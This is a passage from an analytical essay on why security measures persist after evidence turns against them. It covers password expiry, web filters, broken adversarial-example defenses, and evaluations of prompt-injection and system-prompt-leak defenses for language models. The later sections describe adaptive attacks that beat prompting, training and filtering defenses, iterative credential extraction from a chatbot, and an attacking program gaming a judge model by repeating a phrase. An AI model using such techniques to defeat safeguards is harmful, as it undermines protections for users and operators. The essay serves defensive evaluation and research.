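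Microsoft's assurance was therefore too optimistic. The old filter ran on every site by default. A good policy protects better than the filter did, but only on sites whose owners have written one. Most policies are useless, and visitors to sites with a useless policy or none at all got nothing to replace the filter. They lost little, though, because attackers could easily get past the filter.

### Buying time before a repair

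Blocklists remain common in web application firewalls, which sit in front of a website and reject requests containing known attack strings. OWASP does not recommend these firewalls for preventing cross-site scripting (XSS). It calls them unreliable because people regularly discover new bypasses, and notes that they leave the underlying flaw in place. They also miss attacks that take place entirely inside the browser.

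A firewall can still be useful between the discovery of a flaw and its repair. A hospital that buys its software from a supplier can't rewrite the faulty command. It has to wait for an update, test it and find a quiet night to install it. Someone can add a firewall rule in minutes. MOVEit's maker issued patches for three critical flaws over about two weeks in 2023, and Cl0p claimed responsibility for the attacks during that time. Even a filter that misses some attacks may be worth having in such a period, particularly against criminals who send the same attack to thousands of targets without adapting it. CGISecurity's *Data Validation*, a copy of a chapter from an older OWASP guide, says that rejecting known-bad data "can limit exposure", but that the list probably can't be kept up to date.

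This is a good argument for a temporary rule aimed at a particular flaw, but a weaker one for a general list of suspicious strings that stays in place for years. If the flaw is in a field that should hold an order number, a temporary rule can reject anything except digits, which makes it a small allowlist and much harder to evade. The time is useful only if someone uses it to repair the flaw, and Nava's experience suggests that a message saying the attack was stopped makes developers less willing to do so. RC4 also stayed in use after the emergency that had justified it was over. A firewall rule should therefore have an end date, and its owner should keep listing the flaw as unrepaired until someone has changed the code.

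## Forced password changes and why rules are hard to remove

For decades, many organizations made people change their passwords every few months. By 2010, researchers had shown that this rule often failed to keep an intruder out. But the rule did no harm as obvious as the leaks and broken pages that helped persuade Google and Microsoft to drop their browser filters, and it stayed in use. NIST advised against it in 2017 and prohibited it in 2025. One reason for the delay is that new evidence can easily justify adding a security measure but rarely justifies removing one.

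### Why measures accumulate

Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, set out the problem in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (2016). He starts from the difficulty Saltzer and Schroeder described, that an incident can show a system is insecure but no observation can show it is secure. He derives three claims from this, which are easiest to follow using passwords as an example.

Herley's first claim is that a prediction with no date can come true but can never be proved false. If someone warns that an attacker will guess a certain six-character bank password, ten years without a break-in would not prove the warning wrong. Herley mentions that he had used a password of six lowercase characters at a major online retailer for fifteen years without incident.

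The second claim is that no observation can refute a statement that a security measure is necessary. For example, to refute the rule that a secure password must have at least eight characters, someone would have to produce a shorter password that is secure. But nobody can observe that a password is secure, since someone may still guess it later.

The third claim is that people very easily start treating a measure that is enough to stop an attack as a necessary one, and then find it very hard to go back. A random password of more than 40 characters, for example, is surely enough to defeat guessing. If a security officer then insists that everyone needs one, no evidence can prove him wrong, for the same reason as before.

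By contrast, one counterexample refutes the claim that a measure is enough. If a company believes eight characters are enough and an attacker guesses an eight-character password, the company knows it was wrong and may raise the minimum to ten. But no event will show that ten was more than it needed. Herley concludes that security measures can only "ratchet upward".

Few people would claim that regular password changes are strictly necessary. They say that changes improve security, which sounds easier to test. One could compare people who change their passwords regularly with people who don't, and if the first group suffers fewer break-ins, the claim is established. But if there is no difference, Herley points out, a supporter of the rule still has three possible replies:

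- The rule is a backup, and a backup makes no difference until the main defense fails. Passengers on ships with and without lifeboats have the same experience unless the ship sinks.
- Attackers currently have an easier way in, but they may turn to old passwords once someone closes it.
- The attack is too rare for the comparison to detect. If it affects one user in a million each year, a company with 10,000 employees should expect one case a century.

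Any of these replies may be correct. But if supporters can always fall back on one of them, no result would count against the rule. Herley proposes making them state in advance the conditions under which the rule should produce a visible difference. If those conditions hold and no difference appears, the claim is false. The conditions have to be specific. "Given a sufficiently motivated attacker" is too vague, because nobody can establish that an attacker was motivated enough.

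The same reasoning explains why people often keep using a defense after it is broken. A successful attack shows that the defense is not enough, but does not rule out that it helps a little, against some attackers, some of the time. This hardly matters for a signature algorithm, since a signature that criminals can forge no longer serves its purpose. But a filter or a password rule is usually one layer among several, so its owner can keep it while admitting that attackers get past it.

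### Can anyone argue a measure out?

The security writer Bruce Schneier called Herley's argument "both true and not true" in *The Unfalsifiability of Security Claims* (2016). He agreed that it is easier to demand that all airline passengers take off their shoes than to show that they needn't. But he thought defenders could still estimate each measure's benefits and drawbacks, compare them and choose, even if this is often "more of an art than a science". Herley replied in the comments that he agreed and wished people did this more. He worried that they would dismiss any finding that a measure brought no benefit by appealing to a sufficiently motivated attacker.

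Schneier's objection seems right, and it limits what follows from Herley's argument. An organization can stop acting on a claim without refuting it. Years of data showing no difference make a large benefit unlikely, even if they can't exclude a small one, and a small benefit may not be worth the trouble. In *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit*, Herley and van Oorschot accept that falsification is not a complete test of what counts as science, partly because people can disagree about what refutes a claim.

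Another commenter on Schneier's post noted that one can retire a measure by adopting another that does everything the first did. Most of the withdrawn ciphers were retired this way. AES did the same job as RC4 but better, so nobody had to prove that RC4 was useless. Password rules are harder to retire this way because the usual alternatives, such as a second login step, don't do exactly the same job.

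Martijn Dekker, who is responsible for information security at the Dutch bank ABN AMRO, thinks the inability to remove security measures has become a danger in itself. In *Uncertainty in Security* (2025), his inaugural lecture at the University of Amsterdam, he combined Herley's argument with an account of incentives. Recent European laws can make executives personally liable for security failures, so they prefer to be cautious, and a growing industry is ready to sell them more products. They readily believe that a new control (a security measure or procedure) will help, but are hard to persuade that they can safely drop an old one. Organizations therefore accumulate overlapping controls whose effects nobody knows. Dekker calls this aging process "cyber senescence" and fears it could end in collapse.

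Dekker's account of incentives is convincing, but his evidence that wasteful controls accumulate is thin. He says that NIST's general security framework has grown from about 400 controls to about 1,200, but he doesn't explain how he counted, and a longer list isn't necessarily wasteful, because organizations also have more to protect. He also cites the faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software that crashed about 8.5 million computers in 2024. That incident shows that a security product can do great harm, but customers wanted and actively used the software, so it wasn't an obsolete control that nobody had dared to remove. Dekker mainly presents managing this waste as a subject for research.

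### What an old password reveals about a new one

Forced password changes once had two justifications. When computers were slow, an attacker might need months to work out a password from a stolen password file, so a monthly change could replace the password before he finished. Faster computers removed that advantage for most passwords people choose. The other justification was that a change would lock out an intruder who had obtained a password without anyone noticing.

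Even in theory, this second benefit is limited. A thief who steals a password at a random point in a 90-day cycle has 45 days on average to use it, and changing the password later can't undo damage he does on the first day. The change helps only if he wants to keep coming back and can't guess the new password.

Zhang, Monrose and Reiter (2010), in *The Security of Modern Password Expiration*, studied whether an attacker who knows an old password can guess the new one. They obtained old password records from the University of North Carolina, which made staff and students change their passwords every three months. A password needed at least eight characters, including a letter, a digit and a symbol, and nobody could reuse one within a year. The records covered 10,374 closed accounts, with between 4 and 15 successive passwords for each. They contained only hashes, so the researchers had to crack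 them, and recovered 31,075 of the 51,141 passwords. This left 7,752 accounts for which they knew at least one password besides the last.

They then wrote a program to guess a later password from an earlier one. It applied the kinds of small changes people make when forced to choose a new password, such as raising a digit by one, doubling an exclamation mark, capitalizing a letter or moving the digits to the front. One version had 534 such changes and tried combinations of up to three. The researchers used four fifths of the accounts to determine which changes the program should try first, and tested it on the rest.

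The four most successful single changes replaced 1 with 2, 2 with 3, 3 with 4 and 4 with 5. The fifth replaced an exclamation mark with an @ sign, which are Shift+1 and Shift+2 on an American keyboard.

| Attacker's situation | Share of accounts where the old password gave away a later one |
|---|---|
| Can test guesses on his own computer | 41%, in under three seconds each on average |
| Must guess on the login page, five tries | 13% |
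| Must guess on the login page, ten tries | 18% |

A program using only the 50 most successful changes eventually found the later password for 17% of accounts, taking about four guesses on average when it succeeded. Zhang and colleagues report this as 17% in fewer than five guesses on the login page, but that number of guesses is an average. With a strict limit of five guesses, the attacker finds the password for 13% of accounts.

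Stronger passwords were not consistently harder to break. When the researchers ranked accounts by estimated password strength, the program broke 54% of the weakest fifth, 22% of the next fifth, and 40% of the strongest fifth. They suggest that people who have worked to invent a good password may be reluctant to do it again three months later.

The sample probably overstates the problem somewhat, because it excludes people whose passwords the researchers couldn't crack at all. Even if the program had failed on every excluded account, it would still have broken about 31% of all 10,374 accounts by the faster method.

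The study came close to the kind of test Herley later recommended. The researchers checked whether a forced change helps when an attacker already has the old password, which is the situation it is meant for. It often did. An attacker limited to five tries on the login page would have lost access to 87% of the accounts. But the study refuted the assumption that a change reliably shuts an intruder out. The researchers thought their results, together with the annoyance to users, might justify dropping the rule, perhaps in exchange for requiring much stronger passwords.

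### The cost to users

The modest benefit had to justify the time everyone spent changing passwords several times a year. Herley thinks security measures that repeatedly take up everyone's time deserve the most suspicion. Engineers who wrongly believe that a piece of software needs a certain mathematical proof waste their effort once, but a mistaken password rule wastes every user's time for as long as it lasts.

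People also responded to the rule in ways that weakened it. Zhang and colleagues cite a survey of 139 people by Anne Adams and Angela Sasse, in which half said they used passwords that shared a common element. Other users wrote their passwords down or chose very simple ones. One man, whose employer's system stored only his most recent passwords, changed his password repeatedly until his favorite was no longer stored and he could use it again.

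Besides telling people to change their passwords, security advisers told them to use long random passwords and a different one for every account. Each instruction is reasonable by itself, but Herley cites a calculation that someone with 100 accounts and moderately strong random passwords would have to remember 4,525 random bits, the equivalent of the first 1,362 digits of pi. The passwords account for 4,000 of those bits, and remembering which belongs to which account takes the other 525. According to Bentham's Gaze, an academic security blog, the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) compared the older policies to memorizing a new 600-digit number every month.

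### From "should not" to "shall not"

Britain changed its official advice first. In September 2015, CESG's *Password guidance* called for dramatically simpler password policies. CESG, the government's adviser on information security, admitted that its earlier guidance had encouraged complex passwords, which it now thought burdened users and usually didn't stop attackers. It also advised against regular forced changes. Emma W, writing for the NCSC, which had taken over CESG's work, explained why in *The problems with forcing regular password expiry*. New passwords tend to resemble old ones, and people forget them, which locks them out and keeps help desks busy. She recommended other ways to catch intruders, such as showing users when someone last tried to log in to their account so they can report attempts they don't recognize.

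She went further than the evidence when she wrote that more frequent changes make an organization more vulnerable overall. She cited no comparison of break-ins at organizations with and without the rule. Zhang and colleagues could not test whether the rule leads people to choose weaker passwords, because they had no comparable data from a system without forced changes. Even without proof that the rule weakens security, its burden on users is reason enough to drop it if the benefit is small and other measures can catch the same intruders.

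NIST followed in 2017, writing that organizations "SHOULD NOT" make people change passwords periodically or impose composition rules, which require a mix of character types such as capitals, digits and symbols. Organizations still had to force a change if there was evidence that someone had stolen the password. NIST later explained that people choose weaker passwords when they expect to replace them soon, and that small alterations to an old password give "a false sense of security". Schneier (2017), in *Changes in Password Best Practices*, welcomed the new advice and called the old rules "failed attempts to fix the user".

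NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) changed the wording for both rules from "should not" to "shall not". NIST uses "should not" to discourage a practice without prohibiting it, but an organization that does what it "shall not" do fails to conform to the guidelines.

| Subject | 2017 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Forced periodic changes | Should not require | Shall not require |
| Composition rules | Should not impose | Shall not impose |
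| Change after evidence of theft | Required | Required |
| Minimum length | 8 characters | 15 characters, or 8 if the login also needs a second factor |
| Check against a list of common or stolen passwords | Required | Required |
| Password managers | Should allow pasting | Shall allow password managers and automatic filling |

According to NIST, the revision took almost four years and went through two public drafts and nearly 6,000 comments. The new rules are stricter in one respect, because a password that is an account's only protection must now be almost twice as long. Zhang and colleagues had suggested a similar exchange fifteen years earlier, in which users would choose stronger passwords and no longer be forced to change them.

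NIST also relies on a blocklist, a type of defense that works badly in web filters. Blocking passwords is easier because the person choosing a password isn't trying to attack the site, and the site limits how many wrong guesses anyone can make. The list therefore needs to contain only the passwords an attacker would try first, so NIST considers very large lists to be of little extra use.

### Why permission was not enough

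In 2019, between NIST's two versions, Microsoft removed password expiry from its security baseline, a set of recommended settings that many companies follow when they configure Windows. Aaron Margosis of Microsoft argued, as SecurityWeek reported, that expiry is pointless if nobody has stolen the password, and that a company with evidence of a theft would act at once instead of waiting for the password to expire. This leaves out thefts that nobody notices, where a forced change can still help. Microsoft evidently thought such thefts were a poor reason to keep the rule, which it called "an ancient and obsolete mitigation of very low value".

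Microsoft deleted the recommended number of days and left each organization to decide, but it did not tell companies to stop forcing password changes. Microsoft's *Security baseline (FINAL) for Windows 10 v1903 and Windows Server v1903* explains that the change was partly about auditors. If the baseline recommended 60 days, a company with better protections that chose 365 days, or no expiry, would be marked down in an audit and might have to go back to 60. Removing the figure let a company drop the rule without contradicting Microsoft.

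Permission of this kind helps a security manager who already wants to drop the rule. It helps an unsure manager less, because he will get the blame if he drops the rule and an intruder later gets in with an old password. He was in much the same position under NIST's 2017 wording, but under the 2025 wording an organization that wants to conform has to explain why it still has the rule.

In September 2024, seven years after NIST's first, milder advice against forced changes, Matt Hickford told NIST that many security professionals he had worked with still thought it recommended expiry. The draft already said "shall not", but in his comment, *Clarify recommendations about password expiration* (2024), he asked for a plainer sentence stating that passwords shall not expire. NIST did not add the sentence.

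Herley thought the lack of feedback had done more damage than the original mistake. In a 2017 IEEE interview, *Cormac Herley Rethinks How We Measure Cybercrime’s Impact and Cybersecurity’s Effectiveness*, he said people would inevitably get some things wrong, but that finding out the password advice was wrong had taken "decades". He advised managers to describe the evidence that would change their minds about a policy, and to worry if they couldn't.

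The old rule survives in organizations that don't follow NIST's guidelines. The security company Trend Micro wrote in *結局、パスワードの定期的な変更は必要なのか?* (2024) that many Japanese organizations probably still made staff change passwords every 90 days, although the communications ministry tells the public that regular changes are unnecessary. Some organizations may have kept the rule because another standard required it. In an undated article on password policy, SANS, which trains security staff, singles out PCI DSS, the payment card industry's security standard. SANS suggests that an organization bound by such a standard could adopt other protections and document its reasons for dropping password expiry.

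## Machine-learning defenses that were published, broken and repeated

The claim that a defense works is easier to refute than the claim that a password rule is necessary, because one successful attack is enough. Since 2017, machine-learning researchers have broken dozens of published defenses, often with techniques that already existed, but conferences have kept accepting new defenses with the same faults.

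### Small changes that fool a model

Much of this record concerns models that classify images. An adversarial example is an image altered slightly so that the model misclassifies it, although a person would see little or no difference. Carlini (2024), in *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*, mentions altered stop signs that a self-driving car mistakes for speed limit signs.

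Researchers compare defenses by limiting how far an attacker may change each pixel and then measuring accuracy under attack, the share of images the model still classifies correctly. For small color photographs, a common limit is about 3% of the range from black to white.

Attackers usually find these images using the gradient, a calculation that shows whether lightening or darkening each pixel would push the model toward a wrong answer. They change the pixels slightly in that direction, recalculate, and repeat this hundreds or thousands of times.

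### Ten, nine and thirteen defenses

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten methods from the first seven papers on detecting adversarial images. Six did much worse than their designers believed, even against an attacker who didn't know there was a detector. None of the ten stopped an attacker who knew how it worked. Five added no protection, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images such as handwritten digits. One method caught 98.5% of attacks on digits when the attacker ignored it. When the attacker took it into account, every attack succeeded, and the changes to the images were only about 10% larger on average.

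*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defenses accepted that year at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Their designers had argued that they would withstand an attacker with full knowledge of the model. The study left out two others that came with mathematical proofs. Athalye and colleagues broke six of the nine completely, reducing accuracy under attack to 9% or less, and one partly, while two survived.

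Designers responded to this criticism by testing their defenses against adaptive attacks. Almost none did so in 2017, but about a third did in 2018 and nearly all did by 2020. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) then broke all thirteen of the defenses it chose from three leading conferences and found that most of the defenses added no protection.

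The designers had often tested their defenses with an attack that had beaten an earlier one, without adapting it to their own. Tramèr and colleagues used existing techniques more carefully. They chose the thirteen defenses to illustrate different ideas, not at random, but they reported every one they chose. All but one of the design teams acknowledged that the attacks worked, and the other did not reply.

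### When a failed attack proves nothing

The seven defenses broken in 2018 shared a flaw that Athalye and colleagues call obfuscated gradients. One of them, thermometer encoding, converts each pixel's brightness into a few coarse steps, like the marks on a thermometer. A tiny change in brightness usually leaves the step the same, so the gradient disappears. The adversarial examples still exist, but the attacker has no gradient to guide the search for them.

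Thermometer encoding kept 50% accuracy when its designers attacked it. Athalye and colleagues then estimated a usable gradient, and their attack reduced the accuracy to 0%. The original test was misleading because a low attack success rate can mean either that the defense is strong or that the attack isn't working properly.

Some warning signs help to tell these apart. Something is wrong with the test if larger changes to the image don't help the attacker, or if attacks fail even with no limit on those changes. The test is also suspect if an attacker who knows less does better, since a well-informed attacker could always ignore the extra knowledge. The designers' own results for thermometer encoding showed this last sign. In a version with extra training, their attack with full knowledge left accuracy at 80%, but images made to fool a different model reduced it to 67%.

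The two defenses that survived both used adversarial training, which repeatedly attacks the model during training and teaches it to classify the altered images correctly. In the standard version, the designers look for model settings θ that minimize the average over the training images of

max L(θ, x + δ, y), taken over all changes δ with |δ| ≤ ε.

Here x is an image, y is its correct label, ε is the limit on the change to each pixel, and L measures the model's error. Training focuses on the worst change the attack can find, and the attack adapts as the model improves.

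Adversarial training doesn't rely on hiding the gradient, and its designers had checked for signs of a hidden gradient. Athalye and colleagues' attacks succeeded on some images, but not often enough to contradict the designers' claims. Those claims were modest. The standard version kept 47% accuracy under attack on small photographs, where an ordinary model gets 95% with no attacker. Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on unaltered images and gives only limited protection against kinds of changes absent from the model's training.

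Adversarial training needs a strong attack in its training loop. The thermometer encoding paper combined its defense with adversarial training that used a weak attack. Athalye and colleagues reduced the combination's accuracy to 30%, well below that of adversarial training alone. Tramèr and colleagues found the same problem in many later defenses that combined adversarial training with another technique.

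### Better tools, but no way to mark a failure

The field responded with better ways to test defenses. In 2019 Carlini and eight co-authors published a checklist for evaluating them. In 2020 Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein released AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks that needs no tuning. Croce and others also started RobustBench, a public leaderboard that uses AutoAttack to compare defenses.

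Standard attacks catch basic mistakes and make results comparable. But Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can fully automate adaptive attacks, which are designed for a particular defense, because no single strategy would have beaten all thirteen defenses they studied. A leaderboard score is therefore an upper limit on a defense's accuracy under attack, and an adaptive attack may lower that accuracy further.

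Conferences can also accept a paper that ignores the checklist. In 2023 IEEE S&P, a top computer security conference, published AI-Guardian, which applies a secret alteration to each image before classifying it. Its designers argued that attackers would have to hack the server to learn the secret. Carlini (2023), in *A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian*, recovered the secret by querying the model and reduced accuracy under attack from a claimed 98% to 8%. The secret served as a key in Kerckhoffs's sense, but the designers had not tested whether an outsider could work it out from the model's answers.

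AI-Guardian's designers had also reported that an attacker who could replace the central 90% of an image would succeed less than 15% of the time. Nearly all of a handwritten digit lies in that area, so the attacker could replace a 7 with a 1. The designers shared their code, commented on a draft of Carlini's paper and acknowledged that his attack worked.

The next year the same conference accepted Sabre, a defense by Diallo and Patras (2024). They reported over 60% accuracy on handwritten digits against an attacker who could change each pixel by half the range from black to white. No model can be more than about 10% accurate against such an attacker, who can turn images of all ten digits into the same gray square.

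Carlini found a bug in the code used to test Sabre, a defense by Diallo and Patras. The bug had weakened the attack, and *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (Carlini, 2024) reports that correcting one line reduced Sabre's accuracy under attack to 0%. Diallo and Patras then added a component that their paper hadn't described, and said the component was not fundamental to the method. Carlini broke the new version by changing one more line.

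They told Carlini another fix was coming. In his blog post, he says he emailed them six times in six weeks and asked the conference's program chairs for help, but got no details he could test. The new code arrived in late May, three weeks after he published the post, and he broke it by disabling one line.

In November 2025, dblp, a widely used index of computer science papers, still listed Sabre as a conference paper with no notice of the dispute. Other broken defenses also remain in the published record without an official warning to readers, and people can still cite them.

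Retraction would often be too severe, since a paper can describe honest experiments and a useful idea even if its defense fails. A notice attached to the claim of robustness would be enough. But someone would have to check the attack first, because attackers also make mistakes. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* describes an attack whose code let pixels change by up to 20 times the agreed limit. When the limit was enforced, the defense kept some of its robustness.

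This checking currently depends on volunteers. By 2024 Carlini had broken more than 30 published defenses, and he offered to buy dinner for anyone who beat him to breaking the next one published at a top security conference. Breaking a defense typically takes him only a few hours.

AI may make this work even easier. Carlini had GPT-4 write all the code for his attack on AI-Guardian, though he thought writing it himself would have been faster. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) then tested whether AI agents can break defenses by themselves. The best combination of agents broke 87% of simplified, homework-style defenses but only 37% of real ones. Models have improved greatly since, so conferences could probably now have agents attack every submitted defense.

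### Twelve defenses for language models

Testing defenses is harder for language models than for image classifiers. Rando, Zhang and colleagues point out in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that an attacker can write any text, so there is no equivalent of a limit on pixel changes. Whether an answer is harmful is a matter of judgment, and companies update their models without saying so, which makes results hard to reproduce. Gradient-based attacks also work poorly on text, and people still find better attacks than programs do.

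Rando and colleagues mention the opposing view that jailbreaks may be easier to stop than adversarial images, because a model only has to avoid a certain behavior in every context, while an image classifier has to give the right answer each time. That may be true in principle, but it hasn't produced better results so far.

Nasr and colleagues released *The Attacker Moves Second* in October 2025 and published it in 2026 at USENIX Security, another leading security conference. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They thought adaptive testing of language-model defenses was worse than testing of image defenses had been a decade earlier, because most designers reused lists of known attacks. They tested twelve defenses from four families.

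| Family | How it works | Attack success rate in earlier or static tests | Attack success rate with adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting: Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Adds markers, reminders or safety instructions to the prompt | As low as 1% for Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching | About 95% or more for all three |
| Training: Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 2% for MetaSecAlign | 96% for MetaSecAlign, 100% for Circuit Breakers and StruQ |
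| Filtering: Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard, Model Armor | Uses a separate model to flag suspicious text | 0% to 28% | 71% for PIGuard, 90% or more for the rest |
| Secret knowledge: Data Sentinel, MELON | Sets a trap that the attacker isn't supposed to know about | Near zero for Data Sentinel, 0% for MELON | 100% for Data Sentinel, 89% for MELON |

The figures for filters and MELON come from tests with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as the underlying model. Different families of defenses faced different tests, so the table can't show which defense is best.

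With no defense, static attacks on Gemini succeeded 30% of the time. PromptGuard reduced this only to 26% and Model Armor to 28%, so these two filters did little even against known attacks. The prompting defenses did not measurably change which kinds of adaptive attacks succeeded. The training defenses failed because their designers had mostly collected the attacks beforehand instead of generating new ones against the model as it learned, a problem already known from image models.

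MELON runs each task twice, the second time with a harmless request in place of the user's. If the model takes the same action both times, the instruction behind it probably came from outside text rather than the user. On Llama 3.3 70B, attacks succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker knew nothing about MELON and 95% when the attacker knew its design. Keeping the design secret therefore helped somewhat, but most attacks still succeeded.

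Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest with $20,000 in prizes that attracted more than 500 people. They compared the contestants with an automated search on 29 combinations of task, model and defense. For each combination, at least one contestant succeeded, while the search succeeded on 69% of them. This comparison favors the humans, since many people could try each combination and the search had only one run. Among the contestants who attempted all 29, the best succeeded on 75%.

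The paper draws four lessons:

- Small static tests can mislead.
- Automated attacks are useful for finding weaknesses, but surviving them doesn't show that a defense is robust.
- Human attackers still find weaknesses that programs miss, so companies should tell human testers how the defense works and let them try to break it.
- Models that judge whether an attack succeeded make mistakes, and attackers can fool them.

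The last lesson matters because most studies now rely on such judges. In one of Nasr and colleagues' tests, the attacking program earned high scores by repeating a phrase many times. This revealed nothing about the defense, so the researchers checked the successful attacks by hand. Rando and colleagues describe a worse case, in which a designer uses the same model as both filter and judge. The defense then gets a perfect score because it has already blocked everything the judge would count as harmful.

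### Are the attackers too strong?

The attacks often needed so few queries that a patient person could make them in an afternoon, which weakens the objection that hardly anyone faces an attacker with a large computing budget and full knowledge of the defense. The automated search could make up to 800 queries, but when it succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro, it typically needed only 13 with no defense, 14 with Spotlighting or Prompt Sandwiching, and between 20 and 46 with the filters or MELON.

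The objection about knowledge is stronger. In the tests of filters, the attacking program could see how confident the filter was on each attempt. Someone who hides instructions in an email usually can't see how the victim's assistant responds, but may be able to practice on their own copy of the product. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) raised the similar question of whether defenses for image models that fail against a fully informed attacker might hold against a less informed one. Carlini and Wagner's 2017 results are discouraging, because their attacks also beat the detectors without access to the detectors' internal settings.

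The number of attempts may matter more. In one contest task that used Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning mode, 11.1% of submissions succeeded without MELON and 0.4% with it. Against an attacker with a single try, that is a large reduction in risk. But an attacker with 500 independent tries at 0.4% each would have about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. These rates are rough because contestants varied in skill and effort. With GPT-5 on a low reasoning setting, the success rate was slightly higher with MELON than without it.

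The best evidence that some defenses help comes from GPT-5 Mini. The automated search beat it 75% of the time with no defense, but only 47% with Spotlighting and 49% with PIGuard. Nasr and colleagues believe a larger budget would have produced high success rates here too, but they didn't test this. These defenses seem to make attacks on some models harder, but they are much weaker than their designers' reports of near-zero attack success suggested.

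As Nasr and colleagues concede, detectors stop some unsophisticated attacks, but they can also reduce how many ordinary tasks a model completes. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 74% of its ordinary tasks with no defense, 72% with PromptGuard, 59% with Model Armor, and only 39% with either Protect AI or PIGuard. PromptGuard reduced completion the least, but it also stopped few attacks. Combining several filters did not solve the problem either. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) had similarly found that, for images, a combination of weak defenses was not much harder to beat than the individual defenses.

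More recent work questions whether the attack success rate is a sufficient measure. In *SoK*, a survey of jailbreak research, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested 13 attacks and 5 defenses using several other measures as well, such as whether an attack works consistently and whether it transfers to other models. The results often contradicted conclusions based on the success rate alone. They also found far fewer studies of defenses than of attacks, partly because an attacker needs to find only one way in.

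*The Attacker Moves Second* left out one promising group of defenses, in which the model plans its actions before it reads any outside text. Hidden instructions then can't change the plan, just as untrusted input can't change the command in a parameterized query, so most of the attacks in the study would have been certain to fail. Five of the paper's authors had helped design one such system, CaMeL, but the paper says that these defenses suit only some tasks and make the model noticeably less useful. For example, an assistant can't plan everything in advance if the user asks it to do whatever an email requests.

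## System-prompt instructions as a safety measure

CaMeL requires new software around the model. Most developers start with the much easier step of writing a few sentences in the system prompt about what the model must not do. They use these instructions to keep the prompt secret, to make the model ignore hostile text, and to restrain its behavior when nobody is attacking it. NIST gives an algorithm a separate status for each use, and these instructions need similar treatment because the evidence against them is stronger for some uses than for others.

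### Keeping a secret

A system prompt may contain business rules, descriptions of internal systems or even passwords, and users have often got chatbots to reveal the whole prompt. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) cites two cases from 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat and Snapchat's My AI.

In *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*, an entry in its list of the main risks in language-model applications, OWASP tells developers not to treat the system prompt as a secret or a security control. Even if the exact wording never leaks, an attacker can work out most of the rules by using the application and watching how it responds.

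One of OWASP's examples is a bank's chatbot whose prompt states that a customer may transfer $5,000 a day and borrow $10,000 in total. Knowing these limits helps an attacker bypass them only if the model enforces them. If the bank's ordinary software rejects a transfer of $5,001, the limit can be public. OWASP therefore sees leaving such checks to the model as the main fault, and the leak as secondary.

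Kerckhoffs's principle, applied to prompts, means that a system should stay secure even if its prompt is public. Some developers, including Anthropic and xAI, now publish system prompts for their chatbots. Publishing a prompt gives up little if it contains no passwords and the developer enforces the chatbot's limits elsewhere.

### Resisting hostile input

Nasr and colleagues had already shown that adaptive attacks beat prompting defenses. Deep and colleagues, most of whom work for Swept AI, which sells security testing, studied how long such defenses last. They gave a chatbot a system prompt containing three invented credentials and tested nine configurations, one with no defense. The attacker was a separate program that sent ten messages a round and used the replies to improve the next ten. The chatbot and the attacker both ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro with its built-in safety filters off.

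Each reply got a score from 0 to 1. A credential counted for 0.3, the chatbot's name for 0.1, and a passage of at least seven words copied from the prompt for 0.05. After 25 rounds, the unprotected chatbot had revealed everything, but no other configuration had scored above 0.7. The researchers then continued each test until the score reached 0.9 or the attacker had used 500 rounds.

| Defense | How it works | Round in which the score reached 0.9 |
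|---|---|---|
| Input filter | A pattern list and a classifier screen each message | 39 |
| Prohibitions | The prompt forbids revealing credentials | 49 |
| Delimiters | Tags mark the user's text as data | 84 |
| Priority levels | The prompt ranks itself above the user's text | 247 |
| Sandwich | Security rules stand at both ends of the prompt | 277 |
| All five together | | Never |
| Output check | Ordinary code blocks replies that contain text from the prompt | Never |
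| All five plus the output check | | Never |

A short test would have been misleading. Over 25 rounds, the sandwich defense leaked in only 0.4% of attacks, with a worst score of 0.05. With each of the five single defenses that failed, the attacker got almost nothing for a long time and then nearly everything in one reply.

Deep and colleagues conclude that every defense that relied on the model eventually broke and that only output checking held. They ran each of the two configurations with an output check three times and found no leaks. (They give the total as 15,000 attacks, although six runs of 5,000 would make 30,000.)

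The count of zero leaks is weaker evidence than it looks, because the output check and the scoring both searched for exact text from the prompt, so the check removed almost anything the scoring could have counted. Rando and colleagues had described the same problem in studies that use one model as both filter and judge. Deep and colleagues acknowledge that both searches miss reworded or encoded leaks, which would still be useful to an attacker who could recover the credential from them.

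One of their results also doesn't fit their conclusion that everything short of an output check failed. With all five other defenses combined and no output check, 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked something, but the highest score was 0.1. A single credential would have scored 0.3, so the attacker never got one. This was only one run, and it included an input filter as well as instructions.

An output check has an advantage over an input filter because a developer can list the three credentials that must not get out, but not every message that might extract them. But a developer who knows which credentials to protect can usually keep them out of the prompt. A separate service can hold the password and carry out the operation when the model requests it. Deep and colleagues and OWASP both recommend this approach, which works against every attack on the prompt, including unknown ones.

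The researchers also tested newer models with their normal safety settings but no added defense. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro revealed everything within ten rounds. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 took 300 rounds to give its worst-scoring reply, which contained all three credentials. The researchers believe Claude was more resistant, and they may be right. But each model also played the attacker against itself, so Claude may instead have been a less effective attacker.

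### Why a better prompt is not a parameterized query

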